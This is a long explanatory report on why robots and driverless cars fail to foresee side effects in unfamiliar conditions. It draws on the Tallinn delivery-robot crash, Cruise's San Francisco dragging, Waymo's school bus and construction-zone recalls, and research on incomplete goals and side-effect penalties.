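# Predicting the side effects of robots outside their training domain

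## What a side effect is and why a new setting hides it

A robot can finish its task and still cause side effects, which are changes to its surroundings that nobody asked for. A delivery robot may reach the right door after forcing a cyclist off the path, and a household robot may clear a table by sweeping someone's pills into the bin. Predicting side effects means working out, before the robot moves, how the movement will affect nearby people, objects and equipment. Robots mostly learn to do this from examples, so their predictions are least reliable outside the training domain, which is the range of places, conditions, people and objects that the training data or simulations covered. The problem affects delivery robots on pavements, driverless cars, and machines that handle objects in homes and hospitals. A crash in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, illustrates most of the problem.

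### The Tallinn crash

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot crossed against a red light at the corner of Luise and Tehnika streets as a city bus approached. The driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*, which relays the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. The delivery company Bolt owns the robot, and Starship Technologies developed it. A camera on the bus filmed the impact, which pushed the robot across the road (Kaper, 2026, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*).

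The municipal transport company, Tallinn Transport, holds the robot responsible. It added that the bus driver and other road users had noticed the robot coming, and that the robot drove away before the police arrived. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a company official who told ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." The company pointed out that leaving the scene of an accident without meeting the legal obligations of a participant may be an offence in Estonia. Its board member Andrei Novikov left it to the police to establish why the robot had driven away.

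Starship blames the way the junction looked that evening. 星島日報's *愛沙尼亞送貨機械人闖紅燈撞巴士釀九人傷，技術故障引發責任歸屬爭議* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report, gives the fullest version of its account. Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, said that it was dark and that an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light may have interfered with the reading of the signal. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position, which made them harder to tell apart, and a light sensor was not working properly. Aaviksoo denied that the robot fled. By Starship's account, it stayed for about ten minutes and contacted a support team to get it off the road.

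These two versions of the aftermath may contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. A robot that waited ten minutes and then rolled away would also have left before the police arrived if they took longer than ten minutes, and the press accounts do not give their arrival time. Starship's own story also contains a smaller mismatch. According to the Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, Starship cited telemetry that put the robot in a safe spot beside the road for "several minutes". Who or what moved it there is unclear. The register links four press reports and no document from a regulator or a court. Nearly everything known about the crash therefore comes from Starship, whose robot crossed on red, and the company whose passengers fell when its driver braked, and both have an interest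 in how the crash is described.

### A familiar city on an unfamiliar evening

Tallinn is a familiar setting for Starship's robots. The company began in Estonia and was already testing there in 2017, and Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* describes its robots as being everywhere on the city's pavements. If "outside the training domain" meant only "in a city the robot has never visited", the crash would be outside the subject of this report.

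A training domain covers conditions as well as places. Each factor in Starship's explanation is ordinary by itself. The robots have worked through Tallinn winters, so they have driven in the dark, and they must have passed many lit advertisements. But they may rarely have faced all of these at once: darkness, a bright panel directly behind the signal, two signals in line from a camera close to the ground, and a faulty sensor. The clocks had also gone back the day before, so this was the first weekday of the autumn when six o'clock traffic ran in full darkness. That may have mattered, but nobody has shown that it did. Snow is a plainer example. Estonian World reports that heavy falls leave the robots stuck on pavements they otherwise use every day.

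One crash with injured bus passengers is very few compared with the roughly 200 million road crossings on which Starship had collected data by December 2025. The best available figures for comparison are the company's own, published on a promotional estonia.ee page, *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* (2025). Starship then had 2,700 robots in 270 locations, which together made 100,000 road crossings a day, and it used the data it collected to train its models.

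That comparison makes the robot look somewhat better than it should, though, because the 200 million crossings presumably include quiet side streets with no signal, in daylight, with no bus in sight. Starship has not published the number of crossings made in front of a red light with an advertisement behind it, which one would need to know how reliably the robot reads such a light. The total also doesn't show how often a robot crossed on red and nothing happened because the road was empty. Rare errors also happen more often as a fleet grows. An error that occurs once in ten million crossings will occur about every hundred days in a fleet that makes 100,000 crossings a day. Starship plans to have 12,000 robots by 2027, which would shorten that interval to about three weeks if the number of crossings per robot stayed the same.

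### Side effects, failures and wanted changes

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a robot that has to carry a box across a room. A vase of water stands on the quickest path. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, the robot has no reason to go around the vase and will knock it over to save a second. The researchers argued that a goal which mentions only one aspect of a large environment expresses indifference to all the others, and that an efficient machine will sacrifice those others for even a tiny gain. Adding "do not break the vase" to the goal fixes the problem in that room, but nobody can list every such rule for every room.

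The same paper gives some reason to hope that the ability to avoid side effects will transfer from one task to another. Tasks differ a great deal, but the damage to avoid is often similar. For example, a robot that paints and a robot that cleans should both avoid knocking over furniture. Whether the ability does transfer between tasks, and whether it transfers to new surroundings as well as task skill does, are empirical questions.

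Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), use "side effect" for any change to the real world that the goal did not prescribe. Here, the term means a change in the world that the robot's actions caused and its goal did not specify. This definition is deliberately neutral. Wheel tracks in fresh snow are a side effect of a delivery, and so is a door the robot opened on its way and left open, which may suit one neighbour and annoy another. A negative side effect is one that the people concerned do not want. Those people are often third parties, neither the robot's user nor its operator, like the bus passengers in Tallinn, who had ordered nothing and had probably never thought about the robot.

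Task failure is different from a side effect. If the robot tips over and spills the soup under its closed lid, it has failed at its task but changed little outside. It is more troublesome when the robot completes its task but causes harm elsewhere. Wilkins writes that the Tallinn robot reportedly continued along its delivery route after the collision. If so, a log that records only completed deliveries could have shown nothing unusual that evening. Finally, a wanted change is one that the goal specifies, such as moving a parcel from the shop to the door.

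The boundary is blurry when it is unclear what the goal specifies. The definition concerns the goal as the robot has it. A delivery company would surely say that "deliver the parcel" always meant "deliver it lawfully and without hurting anyone", so the crash violated the goal. That is what the company wanted, but it is the robot's goal only if somebody expressed those conditions in a form the robot's software can compute.

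### Five steps between a robot and a side effect

To avoid a negative side effect through its own foresight, a robot must perceive the relevant thing, represent it, predict how its action will affect it, judge that effect as bad, and act in time. Failure at any of these five steps is enough to allow the harm, and failures at different steps look alike from outside. The events in Tallinn can be traced through all five steps, though with large gaps.

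**Perceive.** Starship's explanation is almost entirely about perception. With the two signals in one line, the robot may have mistaken a green vehicle light for a green pedestrian light, or it may have lost the red lamp in the glare of the advertisement. Starship has not disclosed which. The bus is harder to explain. Aaviksoo said that no vehicle was approaching near the robot at the time, and that this may have influenced its decision to cross, but a bus came close enough to hit it. The bus may have been beyond the distance that the software treats as near, something may have hidden it, or the robot may have been so slow that the bus arrived while it was still on the road. The published accounts do not settle this. The answer matters because a robot that got only the signal wrong needs a different repair from one that also failed to detect the bus.

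**Represent.** Suppose the robot did see the bus. Driving software commonly stores a vehicle as a box with a position, a size and a speed, which is enough to keep out of its way. The box doesn't represent the people inside, some of whom are standing. The robot's cameras could hardly have picked out those passengers in the dark, but it wouldn't have needed to see them if its software included the general fact that buses at rush hour carry standing people. It is unknown whether Starship's software includes anything like this.

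In the Tallinn case, unlike the vase example, the robot did not touch what it harmed. It entered the road, the bus driver braked, and passengers fell and were hurt. If the bus had stopped a metre short of the robot, there would have been no collision, but probably the same injuries. A predictor that looks only for contact between the robot and other objects would therefore have missed this harm even if it worked perfectly. The less room the robot leaves, the harder the bus has to brake. A bus at speed v that must stop within a distance d has to slow at a rate of v²/2d. From 30 km/h, that is about 1.2 metres per second squared if the driver has 30 metres, and about 3.5 if the driver has 10. (The real speed and distance are not public, so these figures only illustrate the relation.) To foresee the falls, the robot would have had to estimate how hard its entering the road would make the driver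 brake.

**Judge.** This step would have been easy if the earlier ones had succeeded, because everyone agrees that injuring passengers is bad. Judging is harder when a robot waits on a curb ramp. A wheelchair user would see at once that the robot is in the way, but most other people would think it was being polite. In ordinary traffic, a robot can skip much of the judging and most of the predicting by obeying the traffic light. Whoever timed the signals at Luise and Tehnika streets had already worked out when a crossing pedestrian would force a bus to brake, and a robot that reads the light correctly benefits from that work. If it misreads the light, it loses both the rule and the foresight behind it, and has only its own predictions to rely on. A traffic light is an example of an interface, which is any signal, control or piece of equipment through which a robot deals with its surroundings.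 Curb ramps, lifts and doors are also interfaces.

**Act in time.** Once on the crossing, the robot could have stopped, backed up or hurried. It is not known whether it tried any of these, or whether a person was watching remotely. Starship's website advertises its robots as 99% autonomous, according to 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). In robotics, a fallback is what a robot does when it judges that it cannot safely continue, such as stopping or asking a person for help. Starship's robots have fallbacks. Estonian World describes a robot in the snow that asked a passing diplomat for help in a synthesised voice, and the call to the support team after the crash was another fallback. But nothing in Starship's account suggests that the robot registered any doubt before the crossing, and this kind of fallback doesn't help when a robot wrongly judges that it is safe to continue.

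Fixing the light detector might well have been enough to keep the passengers on their feet at this junction on this evening, without any need to consider side effects. But the robot would still depend on the signal being present and correct. If the pedestrian light had been green while a late bus ran its own red, a robot with a perfect light detector would have moved out in front of the bus unless it also took the bus into account.

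### Where the steps sit in the software

Few robots have five separate components with these names, but every robot has a policy, the rule that turns what it observes into actions. The policy is usually a trained neural network. A delivery robot's policy turns camera images and other sensor readings into wheel commands. It can learn to cross when a certain lamp is green without predicting anything about buses. On familiar streets, this is hard to distinguish from foresight because both produce the same behaviour.

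Researchers usually describe the task itself as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For the robot at the kerb, the state might consist of its position, the colour of the light and the distance to the nearest vehicle. The actions are to wait or to cross. The transition probabilities, often written T(s, a, s′), give the chance that action a in state s leads to the new state s′, such as the chance that crossing now gets the robot to the far kerb. The reward might be 100 points for a completed delivery, less one point for each second on the way. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next, which is a strong assumption on a public street. The state here has no entry for bus passengers, so the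 robot cannot distinguish an evening when they fall from one when they don't. Formal work on side effects starts from this gap.

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an action will lead to. A kitchen robot can use one to compare two ways of pulling a tray towards itself and find, before moving, that one would drag a glass over the edge. A delivery robot's world model might forecast where each vehicle will be over the next five seconds if the robot sets off now. A world model is the most direct way to carry out the predicting step, but it predicts only what it represents, and it learned what usually happens after an action by training on data in which harm to bystanders was rare.

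Vision-language models are trained on images and text together, which gives them general knowledge they can use to describe a scene and reason about it in words. Given a photograph of the Tallinn junction, such a model's description might include the lit panel behind the signal, or the fact that people stand in buses at rush hour, although no robot ever collected data on either. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that is built on a vision-language model and outputs movement. Asked to put a cup in the sink, it produces the arm's motions. Those motions won't necessarily avoid a side effect that the language part can describe. The training that adds movement usually rewards or copies successful motions, and a motion can count as successful even if it gets a phone next to the sink wet.

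### Why the task can go well and the side effect stay hidden

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. A change of country can cause it. *Estonian robots headed for US must master crosswalks*, in The Guardian Nigeria, quotes Martmaa of Starship as the company prepared its first American trials. He said intersections were the main concern, because in many places cars may turn right on a red light: "Our robot can't detect that." A street in such a place may have the same lamps and kerbs as one in Tallinn, but a car may still come when its light is red. The shift can also come from the robot's own body. If the light sensor in Tallinn developed a fault, the robot's inputs changed even though the street did not. A situation unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution. This is a matter of degree and depends on what one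 compares. The Tallinn junction was well inside the distribution as a location, but perhaps far outside it as an image.

Neither kind of shift has to disturb the task. The robot can still follow the route on its map, reach the far kerb and arrive. Developers find out quickly when robots fail to arrive, because customers complain and the delivery stays open in the system. They have hardly any comparable way to learn about side effects. The robot's log does not show a passenger falling in a bus or a pedestrian stepping into the road to get round the robot. Those 200 million recorded crossings are an enormous sample of what happened to the robot, but Starship has not made public how much they contain about what happened to everyone else. If they contain little, more data of the same sort will make the robot better at arriving but hardly better at foreseeing harm to others. In a familiar district,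 people eventually notice the recurring problems, and engineers add rules for them. In a new district, or a familiar one on an unusual evening, engineers have no such history to draw on.

Companies deal with part of this by stating limits. An operational design domain is the stated conditions in which an automated vehicle or robot is meant to work, for example pavements and marked crossings in a mapped area, at walking speed, without deep snow. Starship describes its robots as Level 4, which on the engineering association SAE International's scale for road vehicles means that the system does all the driving and handles its own fallback inside its operational design domain. This domain describes promised use rather than training data, so it can easily be wider than the training domain. For example, "marked crossings, day and night" includes every marked crossing with a bright panel behind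 the lamp, even if the training data included none.

After the crash, Starship routed its robots around the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record. This is a sensible precaution, but it only removes one crossing from the operational design domain and does not change the robot's perception or predictions. Its value therefore depends on how many other crossings look the same from half a metre above the ground on a dark evening. Starship works in some 270 locations and has not said whether it has searched them for advertisements behind the lights.

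## Documented cases on streets, roads and in hospitals

Robot accidents seldom get an engineering investigation. The record is usually a press report, a company statement or a lawsuit, and occasionally a recall notice in which the manufacturer explains the defect. Our confidence about which of the five steps failed depends on the kind of record. The fullest public record concerns a driverless car in San Francisco.

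### People the robot hit

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two reports into one timeline.

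The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman started across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

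Cruise knew these streets well, but a pedestrian entering the car's lane from a collision in the next lane was unfamiliar. Cruise staff later called this an "insane hypothetical". But the car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane before it got there. Based on that prediction, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. Koopman finds this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk.

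Nearly five seconds before the impact, the car's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them, but Exponent found that the system did not account for that possibility. The prediction step failed because the software had forecasts for both but did not work out how they would affect each other. A car that checks only for collisions with itself will not slow down for one in the next lane, even though people and vehicles rarely stay in their lanes after a crash.

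The car also braked late. The woman entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car sped up slightly and sent its first braking command half a second later. To stop in that distance, it would have had to slow at about 5.2 metres per second squared (v²/2d), and somewhat harder to make up for the brakes' delay, which an ordinary car can do on a dry road. A human driver could hardly have reacted in that time either, though some would have braked earlier, on seeing the Nissan hit someone.

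The dragging was a separate failure. At impact, the car's body partly hid the woman from its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, and the collision detector recorded a hit from the side. According to Exponent's analysis, as reported by Carrier Management (2024), the car misjudged the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position. The software was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so the car set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before the remote staff in Arizona had connected. A side camera showed her legs the whole time. The car stopped again only because her body made a wheel slip, and it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

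In terms of the five steps, the car perceived the woman only in part and failed to represent her. Its software did not account for the fact that a person who was there a second ago must still be close by. The fallback, a pullover, then caused much of the harm. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen such a quick pullover because of public anger about its cars getting stranded and blocking traffic. If he is right, a measure meant to prevent blocked traffic caused a much worse side effect.

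On 7 November 2023, Cruise filed a recall with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, to change software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed put. By Cruise's description, the recall dealt with behaviour after a collision, not the failure to foresee the first impact. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because, as Cruise acknowledges, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused it of not disclosing the dragging the morning after the crash. The chief executive resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

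Both investigators, Quinn Emanuel and Exponent, were working for Cruise. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel also represented General Motors and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent's report is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Unflattering details, such as the 0.78 seconds, are therefore more believable, since Cruise had no motive to invent them.

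The other cases of robots hitting pedestrians are much less well documented. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports a lawsuit accusing Starship of injuring a woman whom one of its robots allegedly struck repeatedly. A New Jersey cyclist also says he will sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a collision with a robot. These are allegations, and they don't establish which step failed, if any did. If a robot did hit the same person more than once, the second impact would raise the same question as the San Francisco case about which assumptions the machine operates on after touching someone. Two US federal agencies are also investigating a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Education Week (2026) reports that she had minor injuries.

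### Signals, school buses and closed lanes

Many more of the documented cases involve interfaces. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked them, and the company suspended its service that evening. The cars were designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes sent requests for remote workers to confirm what they had detected. With so many lights out at once, the requests came in faster than workers could answer them, and the cars waited in the road.

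The system therefore failed at the last step, acting in time. Although a single dark traffic signal was inside the training domain, hundreds of cars meeting dark signals in the same hour was outside it, at least for the system as a whole. No single car could have predicted this from its own cameras. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they would proceed with less hesitation.

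American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars have a feature that keeps them from impeding priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and move off to clear the road.

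The car detected the bus and stopped for it, but then mispredicted what the bus would do next and wrongly gave more weight to delaying it than to the risk to children. The feature had been in the cars for some time without causing this behaviour, until the new predictor gave it inputs of a kind it had not received before. The street had not changed, so this distribution shift came from inside the robot. The case also resembles Cruise's pullover, because in both the software was acting to keep the car out of the way.

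Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that they no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying still for a school bus. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

A lawyer for the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations in a letter, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, because it did not reach every car until 17 November. But by late January the district had counted 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week that they had continued after the December recall.

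NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, documents one of them well. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This looks like a different failure from the one in the recall, because the car had stopped correctly and flagged its uncertainty, and the remote worker made the perception error. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, which lends some support to Waymo's comparison with people.

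In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix clearly did not end the problem, but each car could still be passing buses less often than before. The first known event caused by the defect happened on 22 September 2025, only eight weeks before the update was complete, while the time since the update includes most of a school year. The total number of incidents would help show whether the rate fell, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that it is hidden, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

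In freeway construction zones, too, a problem recurred after a repair, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where work was under way.

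Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a failure of perception or representation, and the second is a failure of judgement, since the car treats entering the closure as the lesser danger. Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars each cause affected. Elliot Slade, a passenger quoted by SFist (2026), wrote that the car "blasted through cones" at highway speed and drove away from the police. Waymo does not mention a chase in its filing, though the new software did include a better response to emergency vehicles in construction zones.

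In June, Waymo installed software on 3,871 cars that was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when in doubt. The company also arranged more remote help and better advance information about planned closures. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that freeway rides for the public resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

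On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that it has set no date for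 a decision.

The April cars missed signs on a ramp, and the May cars drove between cones from the next lane. Each repair may well have worked for the pattern that prompted it. A human driver who understands that a lane is closed because people are standing in it doesn't need to learn ramps and cones separately. The repeated intrusions suggest that Waymo's cars had learned what closures look like better than what they are for, though Waymo has not published the cause of the November events, and an ordinary bug could also explain them.

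Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The first, for closed freeway lanes, had no remedy yet. The second concerned people directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet, and describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car moved because it could no longer see the officer, the fault is related to Cruise's, because in both cases a person dropped out of the sensor data and the car behaved as if that person had left.

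In 2026, delivery robots in Chicago and in Valence, France, drove into bus shelters and shattered the glass, injuring no one. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* attributes the crashes to the robots' navigation systems, but it is an AI-generated summary that names no operator and infers the malfunction from the crash. An obvious possible cause is a perception failure, because clean glass lets a laser beam through and shows a camera whatever is behind it, so a robot can mistake a pane for open space. A robot may also have detected the shelter but misjudged a turn.

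### People the robot got in the way of

A robot can harm third parties without touching anyone or breaking anything. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street as the light was changing when she found a Starship robot sitting on the curb ramp on the far side. She wrote in CityLab that she forced her chair over the curb beside the ramp to get out of the traffic. The university briefly suspended the robots.

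The robot was waiting to cross and had probably perceived everything its task required. The likely failure is in how it represented the ramp. Delivery robots use ramps to get down to the road, but this ramp was Ackerman's only safe way off the road, and she needed to use it quickly. A map that marks ramps as drivable surface doesn't record that need, however accurate it is. Keeping robots off ramps while they wait solves the problem at ramps, but a doorway or a lift can also be somebody's only way out.

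On Monday 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots filling the pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error that made several robots change routes simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The company apologised, and its statement mentions no technical change. As with the Waymo cars in the power cut, the obstruction came from the number of vehicles, since one robot would have left room to pass. A robot that predicts only the effect of its own movement would therefore not have predicted the obstruction. The software that dispatches the fleet would have had to do so.

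Whether people mind sharing space with a robot depends on what else they are doing. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, studied a robot that carried supplies around a hospital, using the same software on every unit. Staff on the postpartum unit, where mothers recover after giving birth, mostly liked it. But staff on the medical units, who had sicker patients, more interruptions and more crowded corridors, often resented it as an obstacle.

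This complicates the judging step, because the robot's physical effects may have differed very little between the units. It stood in corridors, announced itself and left people to deal with it, but the burden on those people differed. A robot that had learned from the postpartum staff which interruptions are acceptable would have been wrong about the medical units, and it could not have detected the error from its camera images. Mutlu and Forlizzi's evidence comes from observation and interviews in a single hospital, so it shows that such differences can exist within one building but not how common they are.

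### Rates, lists and what they leave out

None of these cases shows how often robots cause harm. Measuring that requires the number of events per mile driven and a human rate to compare it with. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The article also cites the company's figure of a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

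Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends heavily on which human drivers count as comparable. Still, the gap is far too large over that distance to be luck, and a modest error in the human baseline would not close it. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an average driver for a trip across town should take the gap seriously.

Like Starship's total of road crossings, however, Waymo's 82% figure is almost no evidence of how robots behave in unfamiliar settings. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a closed construction zone, and Waymo's cars crash there 100 times as often as human drivers do on average. (Both numbers are invented.) That would be 2,700 of the 270 million miles, and the extra crashes would equal about 0.1% of the crashes human drivers would have over the full distance. The figure would fall from 82% to 81.9%, so it and California's "imminent hazard" can both be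 right.

Incident lists have the opposite weakness, because they record unusual events but not the driving in between. A typical entry, the Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, rests on three press reports and links no regulator's document, although NHTSA has published one. Its "date of incident" is 6 November 2026, the day the agency opened its inquiry, so one entry covers what NHTSA calls a large number of buses passed over many months. A count of such entries would depend on press coverage and filing habits as much as on how the robots behave. A company with more robots, or with robots in cities where more people film them, will have more entries even if each robot is safer. Lists like this are useful for finding out what kinds of harm occur, and this report uses the cases above for that purpose.

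Crash counts and lists also miss blocking and delay. A count of injury crashes would not include the stalled cars in the San Francisco power cut, the robot on the ramp in Pittsburgh, the Coco cluster or the construction zone intrusions, in which nobody was hurt. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise's cars drew complaints about stranded vehicles and interference with emergency services almost from the start of service in summer 2022. If a parked robotaxi makes a fire engine arrive three minutes late, someone can die without any crash to record. Some of these events get into the news, but a person who steps off the pavement to let a robot by will hardly ever report it.

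Researchers can only capture such small effects by watching. *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists* (Gehrke et al., 2023) analysed video of delivery robots on the campus of Northern Arizona University in Flagstaff. Video also records the encounters in which nothing happens, which researchers need to count to calculate a conflict rate. They commonly grade the other encounters by post-encroachment time, the number of seconds between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there. If a robot reaches a patch of path one second after a pedestrian clears it, that is a near miss, but a gap of ten seconds is no cause for concern. Most people on a campus are young and mobile and see the robots daily, so a conflict rate from Flagstaff would probably be too low for a street with many older pedestrians.

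Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (*Sharing the Sidewalk*, 2023) observed delivery robots on ordinary pavements and interviewed passers-by during a public trial in Pittsburgh, about two years after Ackerman's encounter in the same city. The robots distracted and obstructed people, including children and people with dogs, and some passers-by stopped to free robots that had got stuck. The researchers also heard about possible problems for disabled people. The study describes these interactions but doesn't measure how often conflicts occurred.

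## Effects missing from the robot's model, and how it can learn them

A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing them around the house. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, cite the case as an example of a machine that may have done its task optimally, given the information it had. A policy is optimal only with respect to its model. If the model's states record only where the vacuum cleaner is and which squares it has covered, then a pass that smears faeces and one that doesn't are the same sequence of states and earn the same reward. Further training on this model can therefore make the machine faster without ever teaching it to stop for the mess.

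### Six routes to an incomplete goal

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise list six situations in which people leave something important out of a goal. They are writing about symbolic planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions using a model, which is a list of facts about the world. People used to write these models by hand, which forced them to think about each fact. Someone who gets a model from training may never look at most of it.

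1. The designer doesn't realise that the side effect can happen. Nobody thinks of the vase when telling the robot to cross the room.
2. The designer misunderstands a term in the model, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
3. The model has a term for the thing at risk, but the designer doesn't know about it.
4. The model has no term for the thing at risk.
5. The model's dynamics are wrong and show the side effect as impossible, so the designer sees no need to rule it out.
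6. An untrained user expects the robot to fill the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

A missing vocabulary and wrong dynamics are the hardest of these to fix, because a designer who knows exactly what to worry about may still be unable to prevent it. If a delivery robot's model contains vehicles but no passengers, the designer can't write "do not make passengers fall" into its goal and has to use an indirect rule, such as a ban on entering the road when a bus is within 40 metres. Learned rewards have the same weakness. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that software can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness. A robot that knows only positions could learn to stay off a rug, but it couldn't check whether the rug was still clean.

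A robot with a complete goal can still cause harm if its model of how the world changes is wrong. Cruise's software presumably gave great weight to not hitting pedestrians, but the car in San Francisco accelerated towards a woman because it predicted she would be out of its lane in time. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete goal may not be the biggest problem in such cases.

They also see an advantage in learned models, which may have a far larger vocabulary than anyone would write by hand. If the model includes vases, a planner can detect that its plan would break one, even if vases aren't part of the goal. The planner still needs a way to tell which of the many changes its plan would cause are bad, such as asking people.

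### A penalty kept apart from the task

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give the most complete formal account of this approach. They assume that the robot's model is good enough for the task but omits side effects. In their running example, a robot pushes a box across a room by the quickest route and dirties a rug on the way.

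N(ζ, E) is the probability that a negative side effect occurs when the robot follows the trajectory ζ, a sequence of states and actions, in the environment E. The probability depends on the environment because movements that do harm elsewhere can be harmless on a bare floor. The robot does not know N when it starts work. A separate function gives the penalty for a trajectory in an environment, which depends on how much the user tolerates side effects.

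Keeping the two functions separate makes sense because owners can differ over how bad it is for a box to leave dirt on a rug, even though whether it does so is a physical fact. In the hospital Mutlu and Forlizzi studied, N was probably similar on every unit, but staff on the medical unit would have set a much higher penalty than staff on the postpartum unit.

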